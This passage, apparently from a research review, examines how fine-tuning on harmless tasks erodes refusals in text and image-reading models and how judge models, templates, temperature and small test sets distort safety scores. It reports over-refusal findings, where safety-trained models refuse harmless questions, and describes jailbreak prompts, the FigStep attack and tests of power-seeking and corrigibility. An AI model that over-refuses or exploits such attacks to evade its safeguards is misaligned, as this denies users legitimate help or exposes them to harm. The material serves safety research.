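The main evidence on the other side is how quickly safety can degrade. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 harmless examples reduced safety far more than two other acquired abilities. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) collects similar earlier reports, including one in which refusals dropped sharply within five updates and others in which a model seemed stable for a while and then failed quickly. Ordinary skills can also collapse suddenly, as the scores on TRACE's central bank task did, so abruptness alone doesn't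 distinguish safety from other abilities. Directly comparing several abilities in one model gives better evidence.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes that models are *elastic*, meaning that when they forget, they tend to return to the behavior they had after pretraining, because the pretraining data vastly outweighs the data from later training. It reports that more deeply aligned models return faster when researchers train them in the opposite direction. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, larger models also decline faster at first and more slowly afterwards.

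If so, safety is at a disadvantage compared with a fact learned in pretraining, because further training may damage the fact but pulls the model away from refusing. Any other behavior added late and contrary to pretraining should have the same weakness. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found a rapid return after reversed or unrelated training, however long the first stage had lasted, which fits poorly with the idea that deeper training makes the return faster. Its theory predicts that the strength of the pull depends on how narrow the trained set of answers is, and stock refusals are a very narrow set.

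*RefusalGuard* argues that generic forgetting doesn't fully explain the loss of safety, because the internal structure behind refusals shifted steadily as safety fell. But the models in that experiment trained on harmful examples, which directly teach a model not to refuse, so the result is weak evidence about models that lose safety while learning harmless tasks such as summarizing council meetings.

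On balance, the shared mechanism is plausible, and the difference in speed doesn't refute it. Models forget different skills at different rates, and the experiments on wording suggest that part of the speed comes from how developers teach refusals. The difference does undermine the use of ordinary forgetting as a guide to safety, which failed in both the ProxyMix and the gradient-selection experiments.

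In a fairly inexpensive follow-up experiment, researchers could teach one base model to refuse harmful requests with a fixed sentence and to answer every question about cooking with a different fixed sentence of the same length, using equal numbers of examples. They would then train the model on a series of unrelated tasks and test both behaviors after each one. If the two fade together, the fragility comes from the form of the training. If the refusals fade first, something about safety itself remains to be explained.

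## Continual training of models that read images

Developers build most models that read images by adding two parts to a chat model. An encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a small network converts those numbers into the form in which the chat model receives words. Developers then fine-tune the combined model on questions and answers about pictures. This fine-tuning is already a round of further training, and it can weaken refusals before any sequence of new tasks begins.

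### What image training did to chat models

In May 2024, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues compared three image-reading models with the chat models they were built from (*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*). They asked each model 40 questions on eight prohibited subjects, first on their own and then preceded by each of four jailbreak prompts. The image-reading models received every prompt twice, once with a relevant picture and once with a blank one. The researchers labeled all 1,800 replies by hand.

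All three image models gave harmful answers more often than their text-only counterparts. LLaVA-1.5 produced 27.5% more harmful content than Vicuna-13B, the chat model it is built on, when the questions came with jailbreak prompts, and 6% more when they didn't. These figures appear to be percentage points. If so, the 6-point gap is only two or three of the 40 questions without jailbreak prompts, and the 27.5-point gap is much stronger evidence.

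Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison a few months earlier in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, using only text prompts. They also counted answers to XSTest's harmless prompts, so we can calculate d′, the measure of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
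| Vicuna-7B | 9.5 | 74.0 | 1.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, built from it | 26.5 | 91.2 | 1.98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.0 | 68.4 | 2.36 |
| MiniGPT-v2, built from it | 16.5 | 88.8 | 2.19 |

Image training made both models more likely to answer either kind of prompt but barely changed how well they distinguished between the two. Llama 3 showed the same pattern after training on TRACE's tasks.

A classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's image training data as unsafe, so Zong and colleagues removed them and retrained the model. The 7B version still answered 22.5% of the harmful prompts, recovering only 4 of the 17 points it had lost. The 13B version recovered most of its loss. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings also weakens the safety of models that process sound, by an amount that depends on the audio encoder.

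### Harm that depends on the picture

A text-only test can't cover requests whose harm depends on an image. "Who is this, and where do they live?" is harmful only if the picture shows a person. An instruction to follow the advice shown becomes harmful if the picture advertises a quack remedy. A judge model that reads only the text may therefore get such cases wrong.

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard to test two situations. In the first, the picture is safe but the question about it is harmful, such as a request for personal details about the people shown. In the second, the picture is harmful, whatever the question. The test set has 558 safe pictures and 442 harmful ones, which include hateful memes, private photos and misleading advertisements. Each safe picture also comes with a harmless question, and these pairs form a third subset that tests whether the model is still helpful.

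Safety learned from text hardly carried over to harmful questions about safe pictures. After Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety examples, it answered none of AdvBench's plain harmful requests but still answered 85.1% of such questions in VLGuard, down from 87.5%. Training on VLGuard's own examples cut that figure to 0.9%.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found a gap in the other direction, with more misalignment when the test included pictures. They trained a small Gemma model to give racist answers about photos of faces, then had a judge model score its replies to unrelated prompts for misalignment from 0 to 100. The model averaged 41.2 on text prompts and 70.7 on questions about pictures. With the smallest LoRA adapters, the averages were 1.2 and 39.1, so a text-only test would have found almost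 nothing wrong. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap. The paper also reports 39.1, with the same margin of error, for a quite different run, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

### Six visual tasks after safety training

*Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) applied these tests to continual learning. Earlier work on sequences of visual tasks had mostly used models without safety training, which had no trained refusal behavior that later training could weaken.

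They took a 7B LLaVA model that had not yet been through visual instruction tuning and gave it safety training on VLGuard and SPA-VL, another collection of safety examples. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on six tasks in turn, with 10,000 to about 12,700 training examples each:

1. Questions about driving scenes
2. Naming the object in a photo (ImageNet)
3. Writing captions (Flickr30k)
4. Questions about stock charts
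5. School science questions (ScienceQA)
6. Questions about text that appears in a picture (TextVQA)

To test safety, Wang, Che and colleagues used VLGuard's two harmful subsets and 487 items from Ch3EF. *Assessment of Multimodal Large Language Models in Alignment with Human Values* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Ch3EF, a set of 1,002 human-annotated questions about pictures. The set covers helpfulness, honesty and harm, and its harm section includes discrimination, toxicity, illegal activities, physical and other harm, and privacy. Wang, Che and colleagues don't say which 487 items they chose. The percentages that Shi and colleagues published imply that the harm section has 355 items, so some of the 487 must come from another section or a later version.

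The first safety measure, MASR, is the mean attack success rate over the three sets after training on task k. The second, DASR, is its increase from the starting model:

$$\text{MASR}_k = \frac{A_k^{(1)} + A_k^{(2)} + A_k^{(3)}}{3}, \qquad \text{DASR}_k = \text{MASR}_k - \text{MASR}_0$$

The starting model's rates were 0.18%, 2.04% and 6.37%, which average 2.86%. After ordinary sequential fine-tuning on all six tasks, the rates were 76.88%, 25.34% and 25.46%. MASR is the average of these last three rates, 42.56%, and DASR is the increase from the starting average, 42.56 − 2.86, or 39.70 points.

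DASR corresponds to TRACE's Safety Delta with the sign reversed, and it follows the definition of Safety Delta more closely than TRACE's own safety test did. Wang, Che and colleagues score each model separately, use several test sets, and plot the results after every task.

The table shows attack success rates in percent after the sixth task. The last column comes from a second set of runs, in which 0.1% of the training data was harmful, or about ten examples in a task of 10,000.

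| Training | Safe picture, harmful question | Harmful picture | Ch3EF | MASR | MASR with 0.1% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 2.9 | – |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 76.9 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 42.6 | 58.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.7 | 24.9 | 25.5 | 42.4 | 59.5 |
| Replay | 60.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 31.1 | 55.5 |
| Model Tailor | 60.2 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
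| SPPFT | 78.0 | 48.0 | 13.1 | 46.4 | 64.0 |
| Safe Delta | 1.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 24.3 |
| HPA (their method) | 0.7 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

Model Tailor, designed to limit forgetting, keeps only a small share of the fine-tuned weights. SPPFT and Safe Delta come from research on text models. SPPFT freezes the layers thought to matter most for safety, and Safe Delta edits the weights after training, as HPA does.

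Almost two-thirds of the rise under sequential fine-tuning comes from harmful questions about safe pictures. The model refused nearly all of these questions before training and answered three-quarters of them afterwards, but it still handled three-quarters of the harmful pictures safely. One possible reason is that the six tasks consist largely of questions about ordinary pictures, which are much more like the safe-picture subset than the harmful-picture one. SPPFT did worse than ordinary training on harmful pictures but better on Ch3EF, and a single average hides such differences.

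With clean data, HPA was safer than Safe Delta by only about four replies out of 1,487, and the two methods tied on Ch3EF. HPA's advantage was much larger with the harmful examples, which raised Safe Delta's MASR to 24.3% and HPA's to only 7.2%.

### How HPA chooses which weights to keep

HPA leaves the training itself alone. After each task, it compares every layer's weights before and after training, and restores some of them to their earlier values. To choose them, it scores each weight by how much its change is likely to matter:

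$$s_{ij} = \frac{\big(W_{t-1}(i,j) - W_t(i,j)\big)^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

The numerator is the squared change in the weight. H, calculated from the layer's activations on a few examples, adjusts for how strongly the layer's output depends on that weight. HPA computes the scores once with 8 safety examples and once with 128 examples of the new task, then averages them over each column of the weight matrix. It first restores columns that rank high for safety but not for the task. If there are too few of these, it also restores columns that rank high for both, favoring those that matter more for safety. It restores about 15% of the columns in the first layers and 5% in the last. For the other columns, it keeps the new values but removes the part of the layer's update that points in the same direction as the old weights, to limit forgetting of earlier tasks.

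Creating the safety examples does not require access to the original safety data. Wang, Che and colleagues collected harmful pictures and questions and took the refusals from the starting model. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 16 lowered MASR from 7.2% to 5.9%, and using more than 16 brought no further gain.

In the runs with harmful data, restoring the columns that mattered most for safety was enough to cut MASR from 58.2% to 6.0%. Adding the rest of the method raised average task performance from 73.5 to 76.6, but MASR also rose slightly, to 7.2%.

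The table has no comparison of HPA with replaying safety examples. Wang, Che and colleagues rule out repeating the original safety training because of privacy and cost, but anyone who can collect 8 refusals from the starting model can collect 500 the same way. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado nearly eliminated harmful replies from text models using 500 safety examples per task.

### Task scores on different scales

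HPA also forgot the least. But the usual average exaggerates its lead over ordinary training because it includes captioning scores, which run as high as 155.6. These can't be accuracies, but captioning metrics such as CIDEr can exceed 100. The second column below excludes the captioning scores.

| Training | Average of six tasks | Average without captions | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 65.7 | 57.5 | −25.6 |
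| Replay | 69.3 | 54.7 | −21.4 |
| Model Tailor | 68.8 | 53.4 | −10.3 |
| Safe Delta | 73.3 | 59.6 | −6.9 |
| HPA | 75.7 | 61.9 | −4.9 |

HPA's lead over sequential fine-tuning shrinks from 10 points to 4.4. Replay and Model Tailor beat sequential fine-tuning on the six-task average but do worse without captions.

HPA's gains over sequential fine-tuning come from the early tasks. On driving scenes, sequential fine-tuning ended at 19.3, almost the same as the starting model's score, while HPA ended at 35.0. On the last three tasks, HPA scored 2 to 4 points lower than sequential fine-tuning because it restores old weights.

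These results depend partly on task order. When training started with science questions and ended with stock charts, sequential fine-tuning averaged 85.2 and HPA 79.5, although the paper says HPA did better on every measure. HPA's safety advantage was much more consistent. Its MASR was 7.4% in that order and 5.5% in another, compared with about 62% for sequential fine-tuning in both.

### How far the safety scores can be trusted

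The starting model learned to refuse partly from VLGuard's training examples, and two of the three safety tests come from VLGuard's test set. The test pictures are different, but the sources, categories and style of question are the same. The third test, Ch3EF, is more independent. Sequential fine-tuning raised attack success by 19 points on Ch3EF, which is still a large loss of safety, and by 77 points on VLGuard's harmful questions about safe pictures. The headline average therefore depends heavily on the test that most resembles the safety training.

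Wang, Che and colleagues count any reply that isn't safe as a successful attack, but neither the paper nor its supplement explains who or what judged whether replies were safe. In one sample, the sequentially trained model is asked which weaknesses in a pictured person's daily routine someone could exploit, and it replies that the person's quickest escape route is to run out of the house. The supplement presents this as a loss of safety, though the reply doesn't answer the printed question and wouldn't help anyone do harm. The mismatch may be a misprint. But if every reply that isn't a refusal counts as unsafe, useless replies inflate the attack success rate, whereas in TRACE's comparisons they tended to count as ties.

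The tests also leave out several risks specific to images. None of the three sets isolates cases where the picture and question are harmless separately but harmful together, although individual items may come close. The benchmark also omits pictures with tiny changes designed to bypass refusals, and FigStep, an attack that writes the harmful request inside the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 90.4% of FigStep requests before VLGuard training and none afterwards. It would be useful to test whether that resistance survives training on six more tasks.

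### Refusals of harmless questions

The benchmark doesn't measure over-refusal, though VLGuard includes a suitable test. Wang, Che and colleagues used 558 safe pictures with harmful questions, and VLGuard also has a harmless question for each of those pictures. Running both sets would show whether a model refuses only the harmful questions or refuses to discuss certain pictures at all.

Training on this safety data is known to cause over-refusal. After Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on VLGuard alone, it answered 41.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 91.2%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples brought this back up to 80.8%. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that a version trained on VLGuard mixed with ordinary data refused 68.7% of harmless questions from SPA-VL, up from 14.7%. It refused only 4.5% of VLGuard's own harmless questions, but 91.8% when they were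 reworded to begin with "Share". Only harmful requests begin with that word in VLGuard's training data, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests because of the word itself.

HPA aims to preserve the starting model's refusals, and it may also preserve refusals of this kind. This is worth checking because the starting model scored only 0.04% on the stock questions, which are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so guessing in the right format would have scored far higher. The model may have replied in the wrong format or refused, and the published scores don't show which. After training with HPA, it scored 82.7% on the same task, so it doesn't refuse everything, but that score is little evidence of how it handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

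*Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) trains image-reading models to refuse one category of request after another. It reports how often they refuse suitably and how often they still answer questions they should answer, so measuring both is practical in a sequence of image tasks.

The benchmark has no separate test of instruction following either. The six task scores reward replies in the expected format, but only for instructions the model has just been trained on. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, CoIN, showed that models that read images severely forget how to follow instructions when trained on one task after another. The paper also warns that a model can stay accurate while relying less on the picture, which none of the scores in Wang, Che and colleagues' benchmark would reveal.

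## How the judge and the choice of prompts change the result

Most safety figures for continual learning come from a judge model that scores a fine-tuned model's replies to a few hundred prompts. Developers check such judges against human labels on a fixed set of replies before releasing them (600 replies for HarmBench's classifier). A model that has just trained on thousands of one-letter answers may write replies quite unlike those in the set, so the check may not show how accurate the judge is on them.

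### Single letters that count as harm

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of the problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four chat models separately on each of five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, a science collection, ARC and BoolQ. GSM8K and the science collection have worked answers, while ARC has school science questions with one-letter answers and BoolQ's answers are "True" or "False". They trained each model with LoRA in four settings, making five passes over the data and testing after each pass.

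The test had 1,840 harmful prompts: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 1,200 from two parts of BeaverTails and 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each reply was harmful. A second judge, released with SORRY-Bench, checked whether the reply complied with the request.

The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard marked harmful. The replies came from the version of each model that was most accurate on its new task.

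| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science with reasons | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC (one letter) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ (True or False) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

In these figures, Qwen3-8B's measured harmfulness rose fivefold after training on about 2,200 multiple-choice science questions. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies of models trained on ARC, they found many single letters, and Llama Guard had marked many of those letters unsafe. A single letter can't help anyone commit a crime, so these labels reflect the models' lost ability to answer in sentences rather than a loss of safety.

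A model that replies "B" to everything has an attack success rate of zero only if the judge classifies "B" as harmless. TRACE's pairwise test probably counted such replies as ties.

The BoolQ row may contain the opposite error, an overstated gain in safety. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 5.2%, perhaps because Llama Guard treated "True" and "False" as safe. The rate also fell after training on math, so some of the gain could be real, but the paper doesn't report how many of each model's replies were single words.

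The same error can make a protection method look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA cut Qwen3-4B's rate after ARC training from 48.7% to 4.5%, but it also made the replies more coherent. Much of the 44-point drop probably came from the model writing sentences again.

### When the conclusion flips

Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not label the replies by hand, so they could not measure the judges' error rates. SORRY-Bench's developers report a kappa of 0.81 between their judge and human labels, the only agreement figure for any of the judges. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. That test did not use the models in this study. People also checked 100 of GPT-4o's decisions about whether a prompt was innocent, ambiguous or harmful, and agreement was 78%.

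The two judges can disagree even about coherent replies, because one measures harm and the other measures compliance. A model can comply with a dubious request in a harmless way, and compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, harm often fell between the first and fifth pass while compliance rose. In those cases, the choice of judge would determine whether a researcher reported that safety was recovering or still getting worse.

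Changing the prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a much lower harm rate than before on SORRY-Bench but a higher one on one of the BeaverTails sets, with Llama Guard as the judge for both. That BeaverTails set contains only prompts that GPT-4o classified as clearly harmful, while SORRY-Bench also covers borderline subjects such as political persuasion and unqualified medical advice. The model may have become more careful with borderline requests and less careful with clearly harmful ones. However, the starting rate was only about 5% across all the prompts, so both changes could involve only a few replies.

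LLM judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. This is a problem for anyone training a model on medicine, law and finance in turn, because bad professional advice is one of the harms most worth checking for.

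### Running the same experiment again

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety score varies when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B separately on Alpaca and Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Including 50 versions of Llama trained on its own answers, they had 150 models. They collected 432 sets of replies to SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts.

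Fine-tuning on the original Alpaca and Dolly answers made both models substantially more harmful in every case, so the main finding doesn't depend on the seed, but the size of the increase does. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending only on the seed. Many papers report an advantage smaller than nine points for their method from a single run.

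Testing the same model five times also gave different scores, and the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the models before fine-tuning. One fine-tuned Llama model refused a request to insult Asian students in one test but wrote the insults in another.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found less variation when they repeated one task order with three seeds. Attack success had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points, depending on the model and method. Refusals of hard harmless prompts varied more, by up to 4.7 points. Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread well, but gaps of 30 or 60 points between methods are clearly too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

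### Sampling temperature

Models usually choose each word partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how much. At zero, the model always takes the most probable next word. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, Llama was more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, although the ranges across seeds overlapped. Mistral showed no clear difference.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four chat models without further fine-tuning, using four temperatures and five seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different verdicts across the 20 attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests whose verdict changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

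This matters more for a single request than for an average, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. The effect also depends on the subject of the request. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89% falling below Larsen's threshold for consistency. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado left these requests out of their test, which probably made their results steadier. They don't state the temperature they used.

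High temperature can also make a model look safer than it is. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, and Larsen suggests that the replies may have become too incoherent to be useful.

### The template around the prompt

Before a chat model receives a request, software wraps it in a template, which may include markers for the user's turn and instructions to be safe. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with a minimal chat template, then tested it with five different ones. The table shows the percentage of 400 harmful requests that received a harmful reply. Figures for the trained model are averages over three seeds.

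| Template at test time | Starting model | After GSM8K | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, no chat markers | 11.8 | 34.1 | 22.3 |
| Alpaca's text format | 16.3 | 33.5 | 17.3 |
| Minimal chat template | 2.8 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Alpaca's format inside chat markers | 4.8 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Chat template with Meta's safety prompt | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Training on the same data with the same settings therefore lowered the model's safety score by either 1 point or 22, depending on the template. Choosing the right figure requires knowing how the developer will deploy the model. Someone who downloads the weights can choose any template, so a low rate with the safety prompt is little evidence of how safe the model will be in that use.

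Models were generally less safe when the test template matched the one used in training. The version trained with Alpaca's format inside chat markers had an attack success rate of 46.4% with that template and 8.1% with the minimal one. When each task in a sequence has its own format, the measured loss of safety may therefore depend on how closely the latest task's format resembles that of the safety test. This could contribute to the effect of task order, but no study has tested this on TRACE's tasks.

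The template also affects the success rate of automated attacks. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) attacked one Llama model under several reasonable configurations. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message and was 47% without one.

### Where harm begins on a graded scale

Some judges grade harm from 1 to 5, and the researcher decides which grades count as a successful attack. Qi and colleagues counted only a 5, as did Lyu and colleagues. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts anything from 3 up, which includes partial help with caveats.

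In Larsen's results, one judge classified 83.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies as refusals, 10.9% as partial answers and 5.9% as full compliance. The attack success rate is 16.8% if partial answers count as successful attacks and 5.9% if they don't.

Further training can shift replies between grades without changing how often the model refuses. For example, a model that learns to write shorter answers may also give less detail in its harmful ones, lowering their grade from 5 to 3. The model would then look safer if only replies graded 5 counted as harmful, but no different if the threshold were 3.

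### What 240 prompts can show

Beyer and colleagues point out that most safety sets have only 100 to 500 prompts, and that some papers use as few as 40. Before further training, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama 3 gave 14 harmful answers to 240 requests, or 5.8%. The exact 95% interval for k harmful answers out of n is

$$\big[\,B(0.025;\,k,\,n-k+1),\;\; B(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k)\,\big]$$

where B gives percentiles of the beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain proportions. With k = 14 and n = 240, the interval runs from 3.2% to 9.6%. The upper end is three times the lower.

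A common shortcut, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 2.9% to 8.8%. That is close to the exact interval here, but the shortcut is unreliable when harmful answers are rare. With no harmful answers in 240, it gives an interval of zero width, while the exact method allows a true rate of up to 1.5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against the shortcut for small test sets and notes that questions in a test are often related. Forty variations on a bomb-making request provide less information than forty unrelated requests, so even the exact interval may be too narrow.

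Llama 3's average rise to 33.5% is far outside the interval. Its 4.9% average after training to match its original output scores is well inside the interval, and so is consistent with no change. The results for the other two replay methods, 1.2% and 1.4%, differ by less than one answer in 240.

Comparing individual replies helps show whether a change in the number of harmful answers is due to chance. Suppose the number rises from 14 to 24. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the original 14 stay harmful and ten others become harmful, but a plausible one if all 14 become safe and 24 others become harmful. The percentages are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to publish the verdict on every reply.

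### When the judge's errors drift

A judge with a constant error rate would still be useful for tracking a model through a sequence of tasks. But training on each task changes how the model writes. For example, accuracy on the central bank task fell to zero because the answer format had changed. If the judge's errors depend on style, its error rate will also change after each task, and this will look like a change in the model's safety.

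*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of style alone. A language model rewrote 100 labeled replies, half of them harmful, in other styles. People who labeled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories, while its false alarms on harmless replies fell from 22% to 14%.

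Let θ be the true share of harmful replies, q₁ the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and q₀ the share of harmless replies that it passes. The judge then reports

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

If a model's true rate of harmful responses stayed at 30% while its style changed from the originals to stories, the classifier, with Eiras and colleagues' error rates, would report 41.8% before the change and 29.0% after, an apparent safety gain of 13 points.

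Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used this classifier, and in one task order Mistral's attack success fell by 15 points after the final Python task. Python training doesn't produce stories, and nobody has measured the classifier's errors on the replies that a Python-trained model gives. Some of the fall may be real, but its size alone doesn't rule out a change in the classifier's errors. The direction of such a change isn't predictable either, since Llama Guard gave more false alarms on stories.

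If the error rates are known, the equation can be turned round. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With the right error rates, the formula recovers 30% at both points in the example. But a researcher who measured the judge's errors only on the starting model and used those rates at both points would get 30% before and 10.6% after. The correction would turn an apparent gain of 13 points into one of 19. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of sharing one set of human labels between models. The formula also becomes unstable as the judge gets close to guessing, because the denominator approaches zero.

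### Remedies and their costs

Adding a second judge takes little extra work, because it can be run on saved replies and needs no new training. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of replies, but their kappa was only 0.62, since most replies were refusals and two judges would often agree on those by chance. Disagreements between judges help identify replies that a person should read.

Agreement among judges is weaker evidence that a label is correct when the judges make the same errors, and a majority vote can't fix those errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with human labels and found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and wrong. One judge was right 59% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time when the other three were all wrong.

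*Checking coherence* takes even less effort. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to calculate each reply's perplexity, which is high when the text is hard to predict. For Qwen3-4B, average harm rose with perplexity, so the judge might be reacting to broken text. They recommend always reporting perplexity, but they didn't recalculate the harm rates without the broken replies.

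Perplexity also misses replies that are fluent but useless. When Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama for insults to use on a mother-in-law, the model replied that the economy would be a disaster. The SORRY-Bench judge counted this as compliance, although a separate toxicity measure scored it only 0.04 out of 1. A label for useless replies would catch both this reply and the single letters, but none of these studies tested one.

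Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the new task. A model trained on multiple-choice questions would get harmful multiple-choice questions, which it can still answer coherently. This approach requires a new set of prompts for each format and makes scores hard to compare between tasks.

Repeating the sampling or the training reduces random error but does not correct a biased judge. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Repeating the training costs far more. Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Dolly once, so five seeds would cost about $190, and five seeds of a sequence of eight similar tasks would cost about $1,500.

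Human labels are the only direct check on the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses 2,370 replies labeled by the research team and another 4,272 labeled by paid outside workers. The workers had to pass a ten-question quiz, and a check of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether replies were harmful. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, HarmBench's classifier was right for as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and up to 58% of Gemma-27B's.

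Those figures exaggerate how bad judges are in ordinary use. People labeled only replies that another judge had already marked harmful, which excluded refusals that are easy to judge. By the paper's counts, 5,205 of these 6,642 replies were harmless, although its percentages for harmful and harmless replies are swapped. Keeping only the 41 of 100 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but excluded the harms that judges find hardest to assess.

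A smaller audit would suit continual learning, but it has to cover every stage of training. Labeling 100 replies from TRACE's starting model and 100 after each of its eight tasks would take 900 labels, or about five afternoons. In the example with a true rate of 30%, using the 100 labels from one stage to correct the judge would leave an uncertainty of roughly 12 points either way, while counting the harmful replies among those 100 would leave about 9. An audit of that size is therefore better used to estimate the harmful rate directly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have published their prompts, replies and verdicts, so another group could run this audit on the 12 unprotected three-task sequences for Mistral and Llama 3 without training a model.

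## Alignment beyond refusing harmful requests

A model can refuse every request in HarmBench and still flatter its users, invent sources or repeat stereotypes. Most studies of sequential fine-tuning would miss these failures because they measure safety mainly by how a model responds to harmful requests. They also tend to use single-turn prompts and models without tools. Refusal counts may be poor evidence of what an agent is trying to achieve when it works on its own for weeks.

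A few experiments measured more than refusal. SafeAnchor's safety score includes truthfulness and social bias, and Ung and colleagues checked whether forgetting affected groups equally. In July 2026, Elcock, Shen and colleagues published a much broader study, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, which measured 15 kinds of behavior before and after further training.

### Fifteen kinds of behavior

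| Area | Behavior | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests | HarmBench, 400 requests |
| | Refusing them in disguised form | HarmBench, 50 requests in 3 formats |
| Factuality | Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, 817 questions |
| | Not inventing facts | HalluLens, 250 factual questions and 250 about things that don't exist |
| Stance stability | Keeping the same position when the wording changes | VAL-Bench, about 2,000 issues |
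| | Not agreeing with users just to please them (sycophancy) | 3,975 two-option questions |
| Social harm | Toxicity | ToxiGen, 8,960 items |
| | Bias and stereotyping | BBQ, 58,492 items; CrowS-Pairs, 1,508 |
| Controllability | Corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking, survival instinct, short-term reward, coordination with other AI systems | Advanced AI Risk, 7,500 two-option questions |
| Instruction following | Obeying explicit constraints | IFEval, 541 prompts |

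Corrigibility means accepting correction, modification or shutdown by the people in charge. Six of the 15 behaviors come from one collection, in which researchers check which of two written options the model rates more probable. This measures a stated preference, which is weak evidence of what a model would do. A model that had only become confused would drift towards 50% on these questions, so a low power-seeking score would rise even if the model had not become more power-seeking. The list also has no test of whether models refuse harmless requests.

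Elcock and colleagues used three methods to train separate copies of four Qwen and Llama chat models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on competition math (MATH) and programming problems (TACO).

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference solutions. The second method adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x))\big]$$

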